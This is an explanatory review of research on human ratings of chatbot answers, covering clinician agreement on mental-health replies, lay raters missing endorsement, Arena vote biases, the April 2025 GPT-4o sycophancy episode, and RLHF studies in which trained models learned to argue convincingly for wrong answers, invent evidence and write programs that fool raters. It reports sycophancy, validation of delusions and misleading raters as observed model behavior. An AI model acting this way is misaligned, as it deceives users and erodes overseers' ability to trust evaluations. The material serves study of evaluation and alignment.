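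Three raters are too few to test the explanation. Each outlook had only one representative, so the effect of an outlook can't be separated from the habits of the person who held it. The interviews also took place after the ratings, and the raters may have made their reasoning sound more coherent than it was. A better test would ask many psychiatrists to describe their outlook before rating, then check whether those who share an outlook agree more closely. Jafari and colleagues recommend collecting such descriptions in future.

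No psychiatrist rated the same answer twice, so we don't know how often each would have disagreed with their own earlier score. Such disagreement would be noise. The psychiatrists probably differ in principle on boundaries, and possibly on the other items, but the study does not rule out ordinary measurement error.

The ratings also show signs of a halo effect. Across the psychiatrists, ratings of the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, even though a severe harm can be unlikely. Rater B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.901, which suggests that one general impression influenced both. Rater C's correlation was only 0.051, but Rater C gave nearly every answer the same score for boundaries, which makes a high correlation unlikely.

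### Two studies with much higher agreement

Clinicians agreed far more in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations about suicide. The study tests VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health), an automated safety evaluation developed at Spring Health, a mental health company. Spring Health employs the researchers and all the clinician raters.

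In 90 conversations, a language model played a user based on one of ten profiles with different levels of suicide risk, and GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro played the chatbot. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five items: whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it directly, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and respected the limits of AI. The possible ratings were "best practice," "suboptimal but low potential for harm," "high potential for harm" and "not relevant."

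The clinicians answered specific questions, mostly with yes or no, and the most serious fault a clinician reported determined that clinician's rating. All three ratings matched in 74.7% of cases, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 overall.

Agreement was similarly high in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models respond to users with symptoms of psychosis. The researchers took 16 descriptions of patients with delusions or hallucinations from clinical literature, had a model rewrite them as user messages and collected replies from four models. Two people then answered seven yes/no questions about each of the 64 replies, such as whether it validated the delusion or failed to suggest professional help. Cohen's kappa between the two raters was 0.80.

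Neither rater had clinical training, but psychologists and psychiatrists had helped write the questions, and clinicians had guided the raters. The result therefore shows that lay people can apply a specialist checklist consistently, but not whether clinicians would agree with each other.

### Possible reasons for the gap

The studies differ in so many ways that no single one can account for the gap with confidence.

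| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues | Reese and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Three psychiatrists | Three clinicians per conversation, from a pool of six | Two people without clinical training |
| Material | 360 single answers | 90 simulated conversations | 64 single answers |
| Form | Eight five-point scales | Five items with four categories, based on specific questions | Seven yes/no questions |
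| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Three practice rounds, then feedback during the study | Practice on three messages and revision of unclear questions |
| Agreement across all items | Alpha of 0.147 | Alpha of 0.77 | Kappa of 0.80 |

The way alpha was calculated explains some of the gap. In the suicide study, alpha was 0.77 for all items together but 0.45 to 0.74 for individual items. Pooling can raise alpha when items have different typical ratings. If clinicians know that chatbots are usually supportive and usually don't disclose that they are AIs, they will often agree across the pooled items even if they cannot tell a good conversation from a bad one. Pooling may also have raised the 0.80 in the psychosis study, which combines all its questions. Still, the three psychiatrists' highest alpha on any item was 0.209, so a large gap remains when items are compared individually.

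The forms also left different decisions to the raters. Boundaries was the least reliable item for the three psychiatrists, largely because they disagreed about whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI. Under the VERA-MH rubric, an answer that fails to say so is "suboptimal," whatever the clinician thinks of that rule, and Boundaries was the most reliable of the rubric's five items, with an alpha of 0.74. This comparison is the best evidence that a rubric can prevent a disagreement by deciding the question in advance, though the two Boundaries items also differ in other respects.

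Training and selection probably also increased agreement. Six counselors and therapists began the VERA-MH training and practiced on 40 conversations. The four who agreed best with the psychologists' reference ratings went on to the main study, where they rated conversations alongside the same psychologists. Agreement among these selected and trained colleagues may be higher than among clinicians from different institutions.

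Some of the material may also have been easier to classify. A few of the simulated users showed no suicide risk, so "not relevant" was the right rating on every item. In the psychosis study, a user described magical powers and enemies who looked like green shadows, and Llama suggested a protective barrier that could be "physical or metaphysical." Almost anyone would say this reply goes along with the delusion. The three psychiatrists had to make finer distinctions, such as whether to rate an answer's empathy 3 or 4.

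Nobody has tested these explanations separately, so the high agreement may be due mainly to the questions, the training, the choice of raters or the answers themselves. In a direct test, the same clinicians would rate the same answers with both forms, before and after training.

High agreement among raters also does not show that their rubric is right, and these rubrics conflict. Jafari and colleagues give their top score for practical advice only to a tailored, step-by-step plan, and VERA-MH counts evidence-based coping strategies toward best practice. But Reese and colleagues treat any actionable advice beyond a referral as a fault, because nobody has shown that language models can advise people with psychosis safely. Jafari and colleagues also applied their scale to psychosis, so the same reply could earn a 5 from one team and fail a safety question from the other, even if the raters within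 each team agreed closely.

Raters may agree less about a new model's replies than about an older model's. During practice, the VERA-MH clinicians were less consistent on longer replies that covered more topics. In the main study, alpha was 0.81 when GPT-4o played the chatbot, 0.72 with GPT-5 and 0.73 with Gemini 3 Pro. With 30 conversations per model, chance could explain these differences, but a company that measures agreement on an old model should at least measure it again on the model that replaces it.

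### Comfort that endorses the user's view

Clinicians and lay people may notice different things in a reply. *When Support Escalates Distress* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examined replies to people venting or asking for advice on Reddit. The revised version, *What Users Cannot See* (September 2026), has a new rubric and three studies.

The rubric has nine items, grouped into three kinds of behavior:

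- "Soothe" covers comfort, such as recognizing the user's feelings, expressing warmth and calming them down.
- "Reframe" covers new perspectives, such as another explanation for what happened.
- "Endorse" covers stating the user's guesses about other people or the future as fact, agreeing with the user's moral judgments, and raising the emotional temperature.

For each item, the rater first says whether the behavior is present and then scores its strength from 1 to 4. One example of strong endorsement is a chatbot writing "They clearly don't respect you" about someone when its only information about that person comes from the user. Endorsement here excludes approval of a plan to hurt oneself or others, so the study provides no evidence on whether lay people would miss such approval.

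In the first study, two language models scored replies that a chatbot had written with no persona, as a friend, or as a therapist. Both personas made the replies more soothing. Compared with no persona, the friend persona increased endorsement by 0.21 standard deviations, while the therapist persona reduced it by 0.10 and increased reframing. Most of the difference in endorsement came from agreement with users' interpretations and moral judgments. This agreement was often calm in tone, so a rater who looks for dramatic language would miss much of it.

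For the second study, two people with clinical training from a university's professional counseling program scored 60 of the replies. They agreed well on soothing (kappa 0.80) and reframing (0.69), but much less on endorsement (0.40, confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64).

In the third study, 94 American adults each rated three replies to one post, using a version of the rubric adapted for lay people. Single-rater reliability was 0.29 for soothing, 0.27 for reframing and 0.08 for endorsement. The last figure limits the validity of one lay person's endorsement score to about 0.28. In cases where both trained raters had said a behavior was present, the majority of lay raters detected soothing 86% of the time, reframing 67% and endorsement 60% (18 of 30). The lay raters missed endorsement this often even though the form asked about it directly.

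The 60% detection rate comes from only 30 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained raters score 100% by construction, because a case counted only if both had marked it. A third trained rater might have missed some of these cases too. On endorsement scores, the kappa between the lay average and the trained average was 0.41, about the same as between the two trained raters. Averages are less noisy than single ratings, so this does not show that lay people are as good as trained raters, but the gap may be smaller than it appears from the detection rate.

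The results for lay raters were also different in the original version, from May, which used a six-item rubric and had GPT-5.3 both write and score the replies. Lay people saw more escalation in the replies than GPT-5.3 did. Whether lay people seem to notice too much or too little therefore depends partly on whose judgments are used as the gold label.

Lay raters found the replies about equally helpful in all three conditions. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average ratings were 2.73 with no persona, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. Chi and colleagues conclude that the behaviors in a reply cannot be inferred from its helpfulness ratings. This is reasonable, but the comparison only weakly tests whether endorsement raises ratings. The friend and therapist replies differed in endorsement by only about 0.3 standard deviations, and they also differed in reframing, which could have had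 the opposite effect on ratings. Cheng and colleagues compared outright approval with outright disapproval and found that people preferred the approving replies.

Chi and colleagues' trained raters can establish that a reply endorsed the user's view, but not that the endorsement harmed the user. Chi and colleagues base their concern on psychological research linking co-rumination, in which friends dwell on a problem together, to worse outcomes. But they did not measure how users felt afterward, and they accept that agreeing with someone who really was treated unfairly can be appropriate.

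### Raters' backgrounds

If safety depends partly on values and on who is reading, people with different backgrounds may rate it differently. DICES, a dataset that Aroyo and colleagues published in 2023, made it possible to study this on a larger scale. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate people's responses, includes a part of DICES with 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. The 173 raters were balanced by gender and between the United States and India. Jafari and colleagues cite the original study as showing that demographic factors systematically predicted disagreement about safety.

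Each question in this part of DICES has about 72 answers on average, so researchers can see how opinion divides, whereas a panel of three would show only the majority view. Comparisons between groups on a single conversation are still imprecise. If about 36 raters from each country are evenly split, the difference between the two countries has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Patterns that hold across hundreds of conversations are much more informative.

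One of the questions can also mix different kinds of disagreement. It asks whether the chatbot's last reply was unsafe for any reason, including violence, unsafe advice, explicit material, bias and misinformation. One rater may answer "yes" because a reply is insulting and another because it contains a false claim. Whether a reply is insulting depends partly on the rater's taste and background, but a source could settle whether a claim is false.

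*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) provides more recent evidence from DIVE, a dataset of safety ratings for pictures that AI made from written prompts. The researchers divided the raters by background and compared which pictures each group flagged as harmful. Women flagged 9 to 14 more pictures than men for every type of harm, and they also flagged most of the pictures that men flagged. White raters missed 17 cases of bias that other raters flagged. South Asian raters flagged several violent or explicit pictures that others did not, and Generation Z raters flagged more bias than older groups.

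The pictures that men flagged were largely a subset of those that women flagged, so the two groups may differ mainly in how much harm they tolerate. If so, they could rank image generators in the same order but disagree about how many pictures are acceptable. The results for South Asian and White raters vary more by type of harm, so changing the mix of raters could also change which problems a company finds. People may react differently to text, so the pattern may not hold for chatbots.

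Two groups can rate safety differently without both having good reasons. Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings, so a group with more inattentive people could appear more tolerant. A group may also flag more because its members recognize an insult that others do not know, and explaining the insult to the others might change their ratings. Average differences between groups also predict individual ratings poorly, because people within a group disagree too.

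### Error and legitimate disagreement

A single safety rating can combine an observation, a prediction and a value judgment. In a hypothetical case, a user complains that her partner canceled dinner, and the chatbot replies that he did it because he doesn't respect her. Raters can observe that the reply states his motive as fact, but they can only predict whether she will feel better or start a needless quarrel. Even if they agree on the odds, they can disagree about whether the comfort is worth the risk.

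Someone who overlooks the claim about the partner's motive has made an error that rereading the reply would correct. Lay people probably missed many of the cases of endorsement in this way, although the poor agreement between the trained raters suggests that some cases were ambiguous. Clear questions, training and additional raters should all help.

Only data on outcomes can show whether a prediction of harm is wrong. The three psychiatrists rated likelihood of harm on a scale tied to percentages, where a 3, for example, means that a user has a 21% to 50% chance of acting on the harmful content. Researchers could check these scores if they knew what users did next. Without such data, it would be premature to call a disagreement about likelihood a difference in values, because one psychiatrist may be right and the others wrong.

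Raters can still disagree about values when they have seen the same things and expect the same consequences. The dispute about whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI is partly about values, but it is also about consequences, because Rater C worried about isolated users who might have nobody else to consult. Evidence that reminders protect such users, or that they drive people away, might bring the psychiatrists closer to agreement. A difference in values is easier to establish if raters keep their verdicts both when they rate the answer again and after they hear the facts and the other side's reasons.

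Averaging is a poor way to resolve such disagreements. If two psychiatrists give an answer a 5 and the third gives it a 1, the mean is 3.67, which matches none of their judgments. Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice, and suggest recording each rater's outlook and sending disputed answers for further review. A majority vote also hides disagreement. In the VERA-MH study, one clinician disagreed with the other two in 113 of 450 cases, and the researchers tested their automated judge against a consensus that left out these dissents.

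The rule for combining raters' judgments affects a developer's decision about how the chatbot will behave, even when raters' mistakes are random. Suppose each of three independent raters catches 60% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. A majority vote catches 65% of the harmful answers and flags under 1% of the safe ones. If one flag is enough, the panel catches 94% of the harmful answers but also flags 14% of the safe ones. Many clinicians would accept that rate of false alarms for answers about suicide, but a chatbot that often withholds safe answers as a result could leave people without help.

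## Ratings collected from deployed chatbots

Most raters in the studies so far were paid to judge answers to questions they had not asked. People who use a chatbot in daily life know what they wanted from it and are affected by the result. Many chatbots let users rate responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and a large developer can collect hundreds of thousands of these ratings.

Ratings from deployed chatbots have no gold labels, so a thumbs-up on a medical answer shows that the user liked it but not whether it was right. Users also choose what to talk about, whereas an experiment can assign topics, so a difference in ratings between two kinds of conversation may come from differences between the users.

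Because users who press neither button leave no rating, the share of thumbs-up ratings can differ between two kinds of conversation even when users are equally pleased with both. Suppose 80% of users are pleased with their conversations about work, and the same share with those about personal problems. After a conversation about work, 1% of the pleased users press thumbs-up and 2% of the others press thumbs-down. After one about personal problems, 2% of each group press a button. The share of thumbs-up ratings is then 67% for work and 80% for personal problems.

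### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Two days later, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and the day after that it began restoring the previous version.

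OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains its models with several reward signals at once, including signals for whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

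OpenAI says the user ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. But neither account reports a test of the model retrained without those ratings, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the ratings contributed.

The checks before release had mostly looked good. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of them tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. An A/B test assigns users at random, so it can show that an update caused a rise in approval. However, OpenAI judges these tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training, so a model that had learned to earn approval through flattery would probably pass.

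Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update based only on these impressions. It released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

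The testers were right in this case, but one case does not show how reliable such impressions are, and OpenAI does not say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. User feedback was also more useful here than the A/B test alone would suggest, because it was among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it recognized the problem within two days of the full release.

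OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking releases over issues such as deception, hallucination or personality, even when A/B tests look good. For some releases, it planned an earlier trial with users who volunteer to give feedback. In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction should help if users tire of flattery or later regret following bad advice, but a user who never discovers that a chatbot misled her may stay satisfied.

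### Conversations that may weaken users' judgment

Ratings from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, suggest that this happens. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with the potential to "disempower" users in one of three ways:

- Reality distortion means that the user may come to hold false beliefs, for example because Claude confirms that the government is plotting against him.
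- Value judgment distortion means that the user hands moral judgments to Claude, such as whether she is a good person.
- Action distortion means that the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages that Claude wrote word for word.

Severe potential for reality distortion was rare, appearing in 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

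The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Users who sent a message drafted by Claude and then expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me," gave fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. This is unsurprising, because regret was one of the signs the researchers used to identify these users. Users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them gave more thumbs-up ratings than average, and they had no reason to complain as long as they kept those beliefs. Thumbs-up ratings may therefore reflect harm that users notice but not false beliefs that they still hold.

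Claude Haiku 4.5 removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. To check the grades, one person graded 50 conversations on the three distortions and four related scales. Opus gave the same grade as that person in 74.3% of cases and was within one level in 96.3%. But a one-level error can change whether a conversation is counted, because the study counts only those graded moderate or severe. For value judgments, the researchers found no confirmed case of actual harm on which to test the classifier.

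It is unclear whether the distortion caused the higher ratings, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Another possible explanation is that users who want agreement are both easier to please and more likely to receive it. The topic is a less likely explanation, since Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every domain they examined.

Some of the correlation may also come from the classification. Opus was instructed to consider whether the user pushed back when grading reality distortion, and the instructions describe severe cases as ones where the user rarely pushes back. A user who argues with Claude is probably less pleased with it, so this rule would place dissatisfied users in the milder categories.

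Anthropic notes that people who give feedback may not be typical users, and that they are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad. Controlled experiments, such as those by Cheng and colleagues, are better evidence that a chatbot's approval of the user itself raises ratings. In the Claude data, people also rate approving replies highly in conversations they chose themselves and may act on.

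### How length and formatting affect votes

Leaderboards avoid some of these problems. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that voters therefore cannot judge a model by its reputation, which had influenced ratings in the experiment by Morabito and colleagues. But the site does not assign writing styles at random, so a model that writes long answers with many headings is judged with that style in every vote.

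Votes seem to contain some information about accuracy. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analyzed 128,317 Arena votes and found that voters valued accuracy most, although they also cared about features such as length and tables. However, a language model scored the answers' accuracy. If features other than accuracy raise both its scores and the votes, part of the link between them is a shared bias. The analysis also assumes that voters never prefer a less accurate answer when everything else is equal, so it could not have found that they favor errors.

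The French government runs a similar site, Compar:IA. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed about 137,000 of its votes on 116 models. The table shows how much higher an answer's odds of winning were when it had one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival. All figures are adjusted for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | Considered alone | With other formatting | With length and language as well |
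|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

Except for code blocks, the estimates shrink from left to right because these features tend to occur together. An answer with many lists is usually also long and full of bold text, so an analysis of lists alone includes the appeal of those other features. In the full analysis, greater length was associated with 8.3% higher odds of winning, and a more varied vocabulary with 16.8% higher odds. Each effect is modest, since 11% higher odds would raise an answer's share of votes in an otherwise even contest from 50% to 52.6%.

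Votes were much less strongly linked to bold text when people had exchanged several messages with the models before voting. They may have been paying more attention to content by then, or the people who chose to continue may have been more careful voters from the start.

Developers can exploit raters' preferences. According to Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings, Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to do well on the Arena leaderboard. When someone asked that version what time it was, it replied with bulleted options, bold text and emojis instead of answering.

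Arena adjusts its ranking for length and formatting, and Zilinskas and colleagues use the same general formula:

P(A wins) = σ(β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub> + Σ γ<sub>f</sub> × Δ<sub>f</sub>)

Here β is a model's score, Δ<sub>f</sub> is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and γ<sub>f</sub> is the weight of that feature in the vote. The function σ turns the total into a probability. Suppose model A wins 56% of its votes against model B, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer and contain one standard deviation more bold text. With the French estimates for these two features, A would win only 51.4% of votes if the answers matched in length and bold text.

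When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the ranking for everything they had measured, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell by 48. But comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking measured capability better. They recommend publishing both rankings side by side.

Catering to individual taste can also favor weaker models. Fradkin and colleagues simulated a service that collects answers from ten models and shows each user the one they would probably like best. They predict that the selected answers would beat those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the group, 65% of the time. Yet the chosen models had an average benchmark score of 63, compared with 70 for Gemini.

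### Citations that do not support the claim

A citation should help a user check an answer, but it can also make an unchecked answer look reliable. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on chatbots that search the web and cite what they find, and answers with more citations won more often.

The researchers then used a language model to judge whether the cited pages in about 800 conversations supported the claims, contradicted them or were irrelevant. Responses had 33% higher odds of winning the vote for each unit of supporting citations on the study's scale (a weight of 0.285), and almost the same increase, 31%, for each unit of irrelevant ones (0.273). Contradicting citations had no significant effect, though there may have been too few to detect one.

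Voters apparently did not distinguish between citations that supported a claim and citations that did not, most likely because they seldom opened the cited pages. They did not necessarily prefer false answers, because a true claim can have an irrelevant citation. Answers with many citations may also be more thorough, and Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational. An experiment that added irrelevant links to randomly chosen answers would test whether the links themselves increase an answer's votes.

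Jain and colleagues showed raters quotations from sources, and the raters had instructions to check them. A voter who sees only a link has to open the source and find the evidence without being asked to.

Users on Search Arena also preferred longer answers, as raters had in controlled experiments. Length had a weight of 0.334 overall but 0.156 for questions that asked for a simple fact, which made up 19.3% of prompts. Most other prompts asked for things like analysis or recommendations, where users may have good reasons to want more detail.

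### When experts repeat the votes

Expert agreement with users' votes has varied widely. Miroyan and colleagues had three experts repeat 100 votes. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers note that only the user knows exactly what she wanted, so some disagreement does not mean her vote was wrong.

Agreement was higher in *BigCodeArena* (2025), a leaderboard for programming. Two experienced programmers ran the code from 470 conversations and agreed with 80.4% and 86.0% of the users' original votes. They agreed with each other 83.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with the users. Voters on the site can run the code and see whether it works, so their votes are closer to a measurement of results than votes on text usually are.

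Surge AI rechecked 500 votes from the Arena leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer misstated when Dorothy says a line in *The Wizard of Oz*, while the losing answer got it right. Surge has a commercial interest in this result, because free public votes compete with the ratings it sells. According to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), Surge's figure also conflicts with the original 2024 Arena paper, which found that votes agree with expert judgment.

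How bad Surge's figure of 48% agreement is depends on how Surge counted ties and votes that both answers are bad, which Arena also allows. If voters could only choose one answer or the other, 48% would be no better than guessing. But if two people picked among all four options at random, at the rates voters chose them in the data that Fradkin and colleagues used, they would agree only about 29% of the time.

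Some voters do not read what they are judging. *RSI Arena* (2026), a smaller leaderboard that ran at a conference and online, counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers. After this check and further filtering, 1,291 of 1,685 votes remained. Voters also passed 100 of 102 attention checks in which one answer was off-topic. These checks catch people who click at random, but someone who skims both answers can pass them and still miss a factual error.

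Huang et al. (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, found that removing 0.003% of Chatbot Arena's votes could change the top-ranked model. They searched for the most influential votes, so a random loss of the same size would rarely change the leader. Still, a narrow lead is weak evidence that one model is better, even if the votes reflect accuracy.

### Time limits and expertise of paid raters

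Companies also pay people to rate deployed chatbots' answers, and these raters may be explicitly asked to check accuracy. In 2023, Bloomberg interviewed contract workers who reviewed answers from Google's chatbot Bard for the outside firms Appen and Accenture. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarizes the report, which found that some earned as little as $14 an hour. In a passage quoted by OSNews, six workers said their tasks had become more numerous and more complex. They assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise, and some deadlines were as short as three minutes.

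Three minutes is very little time to check facts. Raters in the study by Jain and colleagues spent a little over two minutes on a single sentence and were still often wrong. At that pace, a ten-sentence answer would take more than 20 minutes. A rater with three minutes has 18 seconds per sentence, which may be enough to notice that a dose looks odd but is seldom enough to look it up. The accuracy score she gives would then mostly reflect how plausible the answer seemed to her.

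A company can reduce the number of uninformed ratings by letting raters decline tasks they don't understand. An earlier instruction to people who rated Gemini's answers for the contractor GlobalLogic told them to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it, according to Android Authority, which cites a TechCrunch report. Without such an option, raters have to guess or judge only the parts they understand, and their scores may look the same as an expert's. Expertise doesn't guarantee accurate ratings, however, since the specialists in *DeepFact* missed many false claims in their own fields.

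About 1,800 GlobalLogic employees rate, label and train Google's AI products, according to Fortune (2025). The Nation (2025) reports that as many as an estimated 12,000 workers do so across all of Google's contractors, although the actual number is not public. Fortune also reports on a complaint by the Alphabet Workers Union alleging that GlobalLogic illegally restricted raters from discussing their pay and fired one of them for doing so. GlobalLogic declined to comment to The Nation.

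Low pay probably reduces accuracy less than short deadlines do, since raters in the study by Jain and colleagues barely improved when they had the chance to double their pay. But low pay and poor working conditions could still reduce accuracy if they lead experienced raters to leave.

These reports rely largely on the workers' own accounts, and the three-minute deadline was the shortest that Bloomberg found, so it may not be typical. Conditions may also have changed since 2023. Google could measure how deadlines affect accuracy by giving its raters claims with known answers under different time limits.

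## What happens when models are trained on ratings

A rater who accepts a false answer during an evaluation makes one measurement wrong. If a developer trains a model on the same rating, the mistake also changes the model, because training makes answers like the approved one more common. The harm depends on which changes to the model's answers most easily raise its ratings.

### How approval and correctness can separate

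In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three quantities:

- Correctness is what the developer wants, such as a program that works.
- Human approval is the verdict of raters, who have limited time and miss some errors.
- The training reward is the output of a reward model or another automatic substitute for raters. Training directly increases only this number.

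If raters approve some answers because they look right, a reward model that predicts their approval will score those answers highly too. Training a language model to raise that score then favors whichever changes raise it most easily. When the language model can find the right answer, giving it is often the easiest way to score highly, so the score, approval and correctness all rise. When it can't, it can still raise its score by making a wrong answer more convincing, for example with the assertive tone raters tend to like, which increases approval but not correctness. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less accurate once people optimize for it.

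Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the mathematics for one kind of error, agreement with a user's false belief. In the idealized version of RLHF that they analyze, training reweights the answers a model might give:

new probability ∝ old probability × e<sup>β × reward</sup>

Here β is the strength of the training. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and agreeing answers always score one point higher than corrections. Training raises agreement to 40% at β = 1 and to 83% at β = 3. A model that almost never agreed before training would change much less, because this kind of training can only amplify answers that the model already gives.

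Under light training, agreement increases if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Under stronger training, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, score 4. Corrections have the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.2. Starting again from 20%, agreement falls to 17% at β = 0.5 but rises to 25% at β = 1 and 84% at β = 2. A developer who compared average rewards, or tested the model only after light training, would wrongly conclude that the raters' bias was harmless.

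In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favored agreement and that this preference predicted how the model's behavior changed. They propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement that is just large enough to keep agreement from rising above its starting level. To apply the penalty, a developer would need a reliable way to detect agreement with false beliefs, and different kinds of agreement may not change together. Naveed and Fain found that how readily a version of their model gave up a right answer under pressure did not necessarily predict how generously it assessed a user's work.

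### Raters with three or ten minutes

Wen and colleagues tested this concern on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

For the questions, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, with two reward models, a general one built from Chatbot Arena votes and a task-specific one built from people's judgments of arguments about such passages. For the programs, they trained DeepSeek-Coder 7B but had too few ratings to build a reward model. Raters in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as strongly as raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63)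 and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49).

The researchers then had people judge outputs from before and after training, for 250 questions and 250 programming problems. The 35 raters who judged the questions were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes per question, with the passage on screen. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code on their own tests. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging. The researchers had already dismissed people who did badly or carelessly in a practice phase, including half of the programmers they first hired.

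Training hardly changed how often the outputs were correct, but approval and rater error both rose.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Rater error, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

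The false positive rates come from cases that both versions of the model got wrong, roughly 100 per comparison, so harder questions cannot explain the increase. The raters also did not try less hard with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on questions from both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

Raters did little better than chance on the questions even before training. Raters who judged the model trained on the task-specific reward were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing between two options. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, and take about 15 minutes to read, so raters with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

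Training made the model's arguments for wrong answers more convincing. Before training, it often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterward, it argued consistently for one side and invented better evidence, including statistics. The trained model's faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One program passed all four of a rater's tests, and the rater was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

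Error rates rose for most raters, not just a few gullible ones. They rose for 71% and 76% of raters in the two question settings and for 90% of the programmers, although with only ten programmers the last result is barely significant (p = 0.049).

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, as a control. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. On the question-answering task, this was partly because the arguments stayed unconvincing and raters often chose "not sure," which the researchers counted as rejecting the answer. Raters who were unsure about a wrong answer had not caught the error, so the control makes raters look somewhat better at spotting mistakes than they were.

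### Faults in the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this experiment and found problems in its code. Their reanalysis, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, focuses on the questions about passages, which are mostly stories.

During training, both reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the story. The model being trained received only the opening of each story, because the code cut the text after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it classified 86% to 88% of the cut versions as lacking the information needed to answer the question.

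The model therefore had little chance of becoming more accurate but could still become more persuasive. In the reruns with the original code, the trained models chose the same letter for about 98% of questions, whatever the story was.

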